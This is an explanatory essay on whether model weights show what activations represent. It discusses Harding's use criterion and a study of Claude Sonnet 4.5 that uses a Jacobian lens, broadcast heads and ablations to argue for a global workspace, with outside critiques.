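Under the use criterion, a state can be highly informative about a property without representing it, if its content plays no role in how the system works (*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, 2026). *Use and usability* (2026) adds that even information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if it never reaches other parts of the system. A match with a later head's weights is evidence that the information can reach that head, which the presence of the information alone doesn't provide. The match doesn't show that the information has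 any effect, since an alignment may be inactive on real text.

The weights can also improve Harding's test for use. To remove information about a property, a researcher has to know how later layers extract it. Harding has no direct way to find this out, so uses probes, usually simple linear ones, as stand-ins for those layers. The weights narrow the possibilities for a single head because, apart from the effect of normalisation, its keys depend only on the 64-dimensional subspace that W_K reads. A probe that relies on other directions therefore doesn't show what those keys use.

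### Reading a correlate

The harder problem is that a direction can carry information about several properties at once. Suppose an earlier head writes a direction u at every capitalised word, and a later head reads u and copies the word it attends to. In a text of 1,000 words, 100 are first names, all capitalised, and 20 other words are capitalised because they begin a sentence. Then 83% of the words with u are first names, compared with 10% of all words. Knowing whether u is present removes 0.39 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a word is a first name.

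The earlier head responds to capital letters. Even so, a probe for names would succeed, W_K would match u perfectly, and removing u would make the model worse at predicting names. These results would not establish that the head represents first names, since the alignment would be the same whether we described the head as representing first names or capital letters.

Harding's test for use guards against this by requiring that the intervention leave information about other properties intact. Removing u fails that requirement because it also removes the information about capitals. The remedy is to test on inputs that have only one of the two properties, such as "mary" in lower case or "Table" at the start of a sentence. Sometimes no intervention can change one property without changing the other. If the two occurred together in the training data, Harding allows in a later version of *Operationalising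 Representation in Natural Language Processing* that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

Misrepresentation alone doesn't settle what the earlier head represents. When the head writes u at "Table", we could say that it misrepresents the word as a name or that it correctly represents the capital letter. *Use and usability* discusses a similar case, a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to objects that look like faces. If we go by information alone, the area represents "a face or something like one" and never makes a mistake. We could call its response to an object a mistake if we assume that its task is to find faces, or if we ask how well one could tell faces from other objects using only information in a format the rest of the system can read. In our case, W_K shows the format, but we still have to choose names as the property of interest.

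*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a standard for misrepresentation based on interventions. If a network almost implements an algorithm, the relevant part misrepresents its input where the network departs from that algorithm. This may even help explain a wrong output. If tests on the whole model showed that it closely follows a rule for copying names, the presence of u at "Table" would be an error. The evidence for the rule would have to come from those tests, because the match between u and W_K fits a rule for copying capitalised words equally well.

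Philosophers also disagree about whether a representation's meaning depends more on the part of the system that produces it or the part that consumes it. Harding's framework is meant to work with both views, but the weights matter more on the second. If what later heads do with u helps determine what it stands for, then their query, key and value weights help determine it too, whereas if u gets its meaning from what makes the earlier head write it, those weights are at most evidence of that meaning.

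Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A map of Toronto that is accurate only for the highways works as well as a perfect map for a driver who stays on them, and someone who reads a perfect map upside down goes astray. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. Yetman also objects to defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, because having a map should help to explain every journey through the city, not just one.

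According to Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables feature-related behavior that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. The last condition excludes accidental information. For example, a map carries information about which inks the printer had, but it doesn't represent them for a driver whose behavior has nothing to do with ink.

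A weight alignment is mainly evidence for the second condition, that the system can exploit the information. The third condition can settle the example. If the model stops copying "Mary" when it is typed as "mary", and starts copying "Table", its behavior follows capital letters rather than names, so u represents capital letters. Testing this takes two altered sentences, and measuring W_K more precisely could not replace the test.

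## Do Claude's weights favour the concepts it can report?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which information Claude's weights are best placed to use, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers conclude that the weights pass on content more strongly and more widely when it represents concepts the model can put into words. They based their test on global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. If a language model has something similar, many of its later components should read the same small set of directions.

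Most earlier examples matched one head with one direction or one other head. This claim covers thousands of directions, so it depends on averages and on what the researchers compare them with.

### A direction for each token

The researchers find these directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at one position. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly linear, so a matrix can describe it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get J. If u is a token's unembedding vector, the average change in that token's logit is, apart from the final normalisation,

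u^T J δ = v · δ, where v = J^T u

The vector v is the token's lens vector. Adding some of it to the stream tends to make the model say the token, now or later. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of effects that a direction has in only one context.

Interventions support the claim that these vectors stand for reportable concepts. When the model had to think of a sport and name it, exchanging the "soccer" vector for the "rugby" vector made it name rugby. The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a representation's variance, yet exchanging it put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they exchanged the remainder.

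Other interventions tested whether different computations read the same vector. The researchers exchanged the "France" vector for the "China" vector in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across 16 such relations, the exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. So many computations read some lens vectors, but this may not be true of others.

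The lens has no vector for a concept that needs several tokens, so "blackmail", for example, shows up only as "black". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mainly give the next token. The weight measurements therefore cover the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through.

### How strongly the MLPs respond

The researchers first fed single directions to the MLP in the next layer. For a direction v of length 1, they define

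gain = ‖MLP(v)‖ / (median of ‖MLP(r)‖ over random directions r)

The gain for lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For comparison, the gain for the directions that individual MLP neurons in the preceding layer write along stayed near 1 throughout.

They call this measure approximate because the gain may depend on what else the stream contains. A neuron that responds to v alone may not activate when the rest of the stream pushes it below its threshold. The factor of 10 therefore describes the MLP's response to an artificial input, not how much the MLP amplifies the concept on real text.

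The researchers also measured features from a sparse autoencoder. They sorted these by kurtosis, a statistic that here measures how sharply a feature's lens reading concentrates on a few tokens. For instance, the reading for a feature for numeric limits includes "limit" in several languages, while the reading for a feature that marks the first digit of a page range is a set of unrelated tokens. Features with the sharpest readings had the highest gain, and the bottom half had gain near 1.

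In an appendix, the researchers examined individual neurons to get a better idea of how widely the MLPs read these directions. For each neuron, they found the direction that best matches its weights. They drew the candidate directions from equal-sized groups, so each group would contain the best match equally often if the weights favoured none of them.

| Candidates | Result in the middle layers | Without a preference |
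|---|---|---|
| Six groups of features, matched with neurons' input weights | Up to 42% of neurons match the group closest to the lens, against 6% for the furthest | 17% each |
| Lens vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers | 60–65% of neurons match a lens vector | 50% |

In the second comparison, lens vectors were the best match for only about 15% of neurons in the early layers. The preference for features close to the lens also appears in neurons' output weights, but it peaks later in the model. Both comparisons count only each neuron's best match, so a neuron in the 42% may respond almost as strongly to a feature from another group. Adding up all matches too strong to be likely by chance gives the same ordering.

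### Heads that copy lens directions

To find out how concepts reach other positions, the researchers measured two properties of each head's OV matrix for a set of directions:

- **Gain** is the average of ‖W_OV v‖ over the set, divided by the same average for random directions.
- **Label preservation** measures whether the head writes the direction it reads. For each v_i, the researchers rank all directions in the set by their cosine similarity to W_OV v_i and note the rank of v_i itself. They average 1/rank over the set and compare the result with the same figure for random directions.

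A head needs both high gain and good label preservation. One that responds strongly to "spider" but writes "France" would have high gain and poor label preservation. One that copies everything equally well would get no credit for label preservation, because it copies random directions just as well. Like the copy score for name movers, this tests whether a head passes on what it reads, but it uses directions from the middle layers instead of the vocabulary tables.

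The researchers ranked all heads in the middle layers on each measure, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and selected the best 1%. They call these broadcast heads. They then repeated the selection for five other sets of directions:

| Set | What it has in common with the lens vectors |
|---|---|
| Rotated lens vectors | The angles between them |
| Features with the sharpest 1% of lens readings | Close alignment with a few lens vectors |
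| Features with the sharpest 5% | Somewhat looser alignment |
| Features in the middle half | The model uses them, but they align with no small group of lens vectors |
| MLP output directions | The model writes along them |

The heads selected for the lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the heads selected for any other set. Among the features, those with the sharpest readings again scored highest. Each set was given its own best 1% of heads, which is a good design because the best of many heads will score well for almost any set of directions. The rotated set also rules out the possibility that the result comes only from how the lens vectors are arranged relative to one another. But rotation moves the vectors out of the part of the stream that trained components share, so the features are the more informative control.

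### Queries and keys

The researchers also found that query and key weights favour directions close to the lens more than chance would predict, but less than value and output weights do. They suggest that attention mainly moves these concepts between positions, and that the signals that determine where to attend depend on them less.

They call the measure a composition score, but it differs from the one Elhage and colleagues introduced. They multiply a direction by the query, key or value weights of each head in the next layer, then calculate how much the lengths of the results vary between heads. Random directions score 1 on average. The score measures whether some heads specialise in a direction, not how many heads read it. For example, if four heads give lengths of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 3, but if all four give 4, the variance is zero even though every head reads the direction.

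These lengths can also change without changing what the head does. The gain of the broadcast heads does not have this problem because it is computed from the whole product W_OV.

The researchers examined individual heads by ranking tokens by how strongly each of a head's four matrices responds to each token's lens vector. In one head, the query weights favour British spellings such as "colour" and "centre", the key weights favour both British spellings and country names, and the value and output weights favour words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". On real text, this head attends from British-spelled words back to words such as "Zealand" and "Canadian".

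This agrees well with the weights, and the lens supplies the labels that raw weights lack in a deep model. The researchers only speculate that its purpose is to work out a speaker's nationality from the spelling. They show three more heads of this kind, too few to tell how common such heads are. Many of the readable heads have similar word lists for all four matrices, so the lists don't always distinguish what a head attends to from what it moves.

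### Removing the broadcast heads

To test whether the broadcast heads matter on real inputs, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same with five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens that stay in the top 25 (worst-affected layers) | 67% | 86% |
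| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Injected concepts that the model reports (54% when intact) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

For the last row, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed, while they added a lens vector to the stream throughout the user's message. To report the concept, the model has to carry it from the message to its own answer. Without the broadcast heads, it mostly failed to report it, as predicted from the weights.

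The researchers infer from the first two rows that these heads act on the lens content and not directly on the output, but the control makes this less clear. Removing the broadcast heads displaced 33% of the top lens tokens and changed 5% of predictions. These figures are 2.4 and 2.5 times those for removing random heads, so the two effects were about equal relative to the control. The 5% may be low only because a model's first choice is harder to change than a list of 25 tokens.

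The injection result doesn't have this weakness, because removing random heads did no damage there. A stricter control would still help, because the selection favours heads that respond strongly, and random heads may write less into the stream overall. Removing the best 1% of heads for MLP output directions, or random heads with equally large outputs, would show whether the loss is specific to heads that copy lens vectors.

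The argument as a whole combines several kinds of evidence:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors stand for concepts the model can report | Derivatives on 1,000 prompts, then interventions |
| Later MLPs respond strongly and widely to them | Weights |
| Some heads copy them between positions | Weights |
| The model needs these heads to report an injected concept | Ablation |
| Heads use these concepts to decide where to attend | Weights, with a weaker preference |

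Even the steps based on weights depend on text, because the researchers needed prompts to find the lens vectors and activations to train the features.

### Are lens vectors amplified by construction?

The outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to respond to the study disagree, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about how much the weight measurements establish. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, count the broad connections of lens directions among the parallels with the brain. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that we should expect the lens to pick vectors with large internal effects, so its vectors could all be unusually influential even if each acted through a different mechanism.

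The definition of the lens supports this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a lens vector as the exact steepest first-order steering direction across contexts, meaning that no other small change of the same length raises the token's score more on average. Later layers are one way for this large effect to reach the output.

We can see the bias more precisely by comparing neighbouring layers. Let v′ be a token's lens vector one layer later, and let M be the average linear effect of the layer in between. If we ignore attention and treat the average of a product as the product of the averages, then

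v = v′ + M^T v′

The second term is the input direction that most strongly affects the layer's output along v′. Every lens vector is therefore tilted towards something the next layer reads.

Suppose this layer only reads the amount along a direction r and writes 0.3 times that amount along v′, where r and v′ are perpendicular and of length 1. Then v = v′ + 0.3r. After we scale v to length 1, the layer's response to it is 0.3 × 0.3 / √1.09, or 0.086. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the response to a typical random direction is 0.3 / √768, or 0.011. The gain is about 8, close to the figure for Claude, although this layer serves a single token and broadcasts nothing.

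However, the bias doesn't guarantee a high gain. If the layer read 383 other directions just as strongly and wrote them elsewhere, a random direction would typically get a response of 0.21, and the gain of v would drop to 0.4. How much of Claude's factor of 10 comes from the definition therefore depends on details such as how many other directions the layer reads, how strongly it reads them and where it writes them.

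The same bias applies to heads, because the lens also includes effects on later positions. A head that carries information forward adds a multiple of W_OV^T v′ to the lens vector. When the head reads that part, it writes W_OV W_OV^T v′, whose dot product with v′ is ‖W_OV^T v′‖², which can't be negative. So the definition favours label preservation as well as gain, though any one head's share of a lens vector may be tiny.

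The controls only partly address this objection. Rotating the lens vectors destroys their connection to the later weights, whether that connection comes from training or from how the vectors are defined, so comparing against the rotated set can't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing against MLP output directions can't either, since they weren't selected for their effect on the output.

The features are more useful evidence because the autoencoder learns them from activations, not from their effects. Sorting them by kurtosis still relies on the lens, but kurtosis measures how concentrated a reading is, not how large. In the early part of the middle layers, the features with the most concentrated readings had a higher gain than the lens vectors. If amplification came only from how the researchers calculate lens vectors, features that merely resemble them should have been amplified less.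 The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, since they aren't tied to single tokens.

The early layers also suggest that the effect isn't purely an artifact of how the lens vectors are calculated. The researchers use the same method there, but the vectors' gain is only about 1. This evidence isn't decisive, because averaging over prompts may work badly so far from the output and produce vectors with little effect in any particular context.

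A variant of the lens that the researchers describe could test the objection more directly. It switches off attention between positions and counts only a change's effect at its own position. Its vectors would not be biased towards what heads carry forward, so if a set of heads still copied them unusually well, it would be harder to attribute that to how the vectors are defined. For the MLPs, one could measure the gain of plain unembedding vectors, which don't depend on the layers in between.

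### One relay or many?

Butlin and colleagues also find the evidence for broadcast heads inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head that copies 300 of 1,000 lens vectors perfectly and scrambles the rest would have an average 1/rank of about 0.3. A head that always ranks the right vector third would score almost the same, 0.33, even though it relays all the concepts imprecisely rather than a fraction of them perfectly. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that copy most lens vectors with high fidelity, and they think someone may well find such heads.

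The weights could favour reportable concepts on average even if the model has no shared workspace. One group of heads might copy animals and another countries, with no common mechanism for relaying both. The ablation doesn't rule this out, because the researchers removed all the broadcast heads together. A better test would be to remove the heads one at a time and record which injected concepts the model can no longer report.

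Work on open models has so far given more support to the lens than to the weight measurements. *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the study's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens helps to read it. He thinks it makes sense for a concept that many circuits write and read to have one consistent direction, much as shared code has a standard interface. A concept that passes between only two circuits might not use that direction.

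Nanda is not convinced of all the finer claims about this memory's properties, such as those in the part of the study with the weight measurements. He finds the evidence there largely plausible, but suspects that some of it has other explanations or won't hold in other models. The researchers have released code for the lens, so others can repeat the measurements on models whose weights are public.
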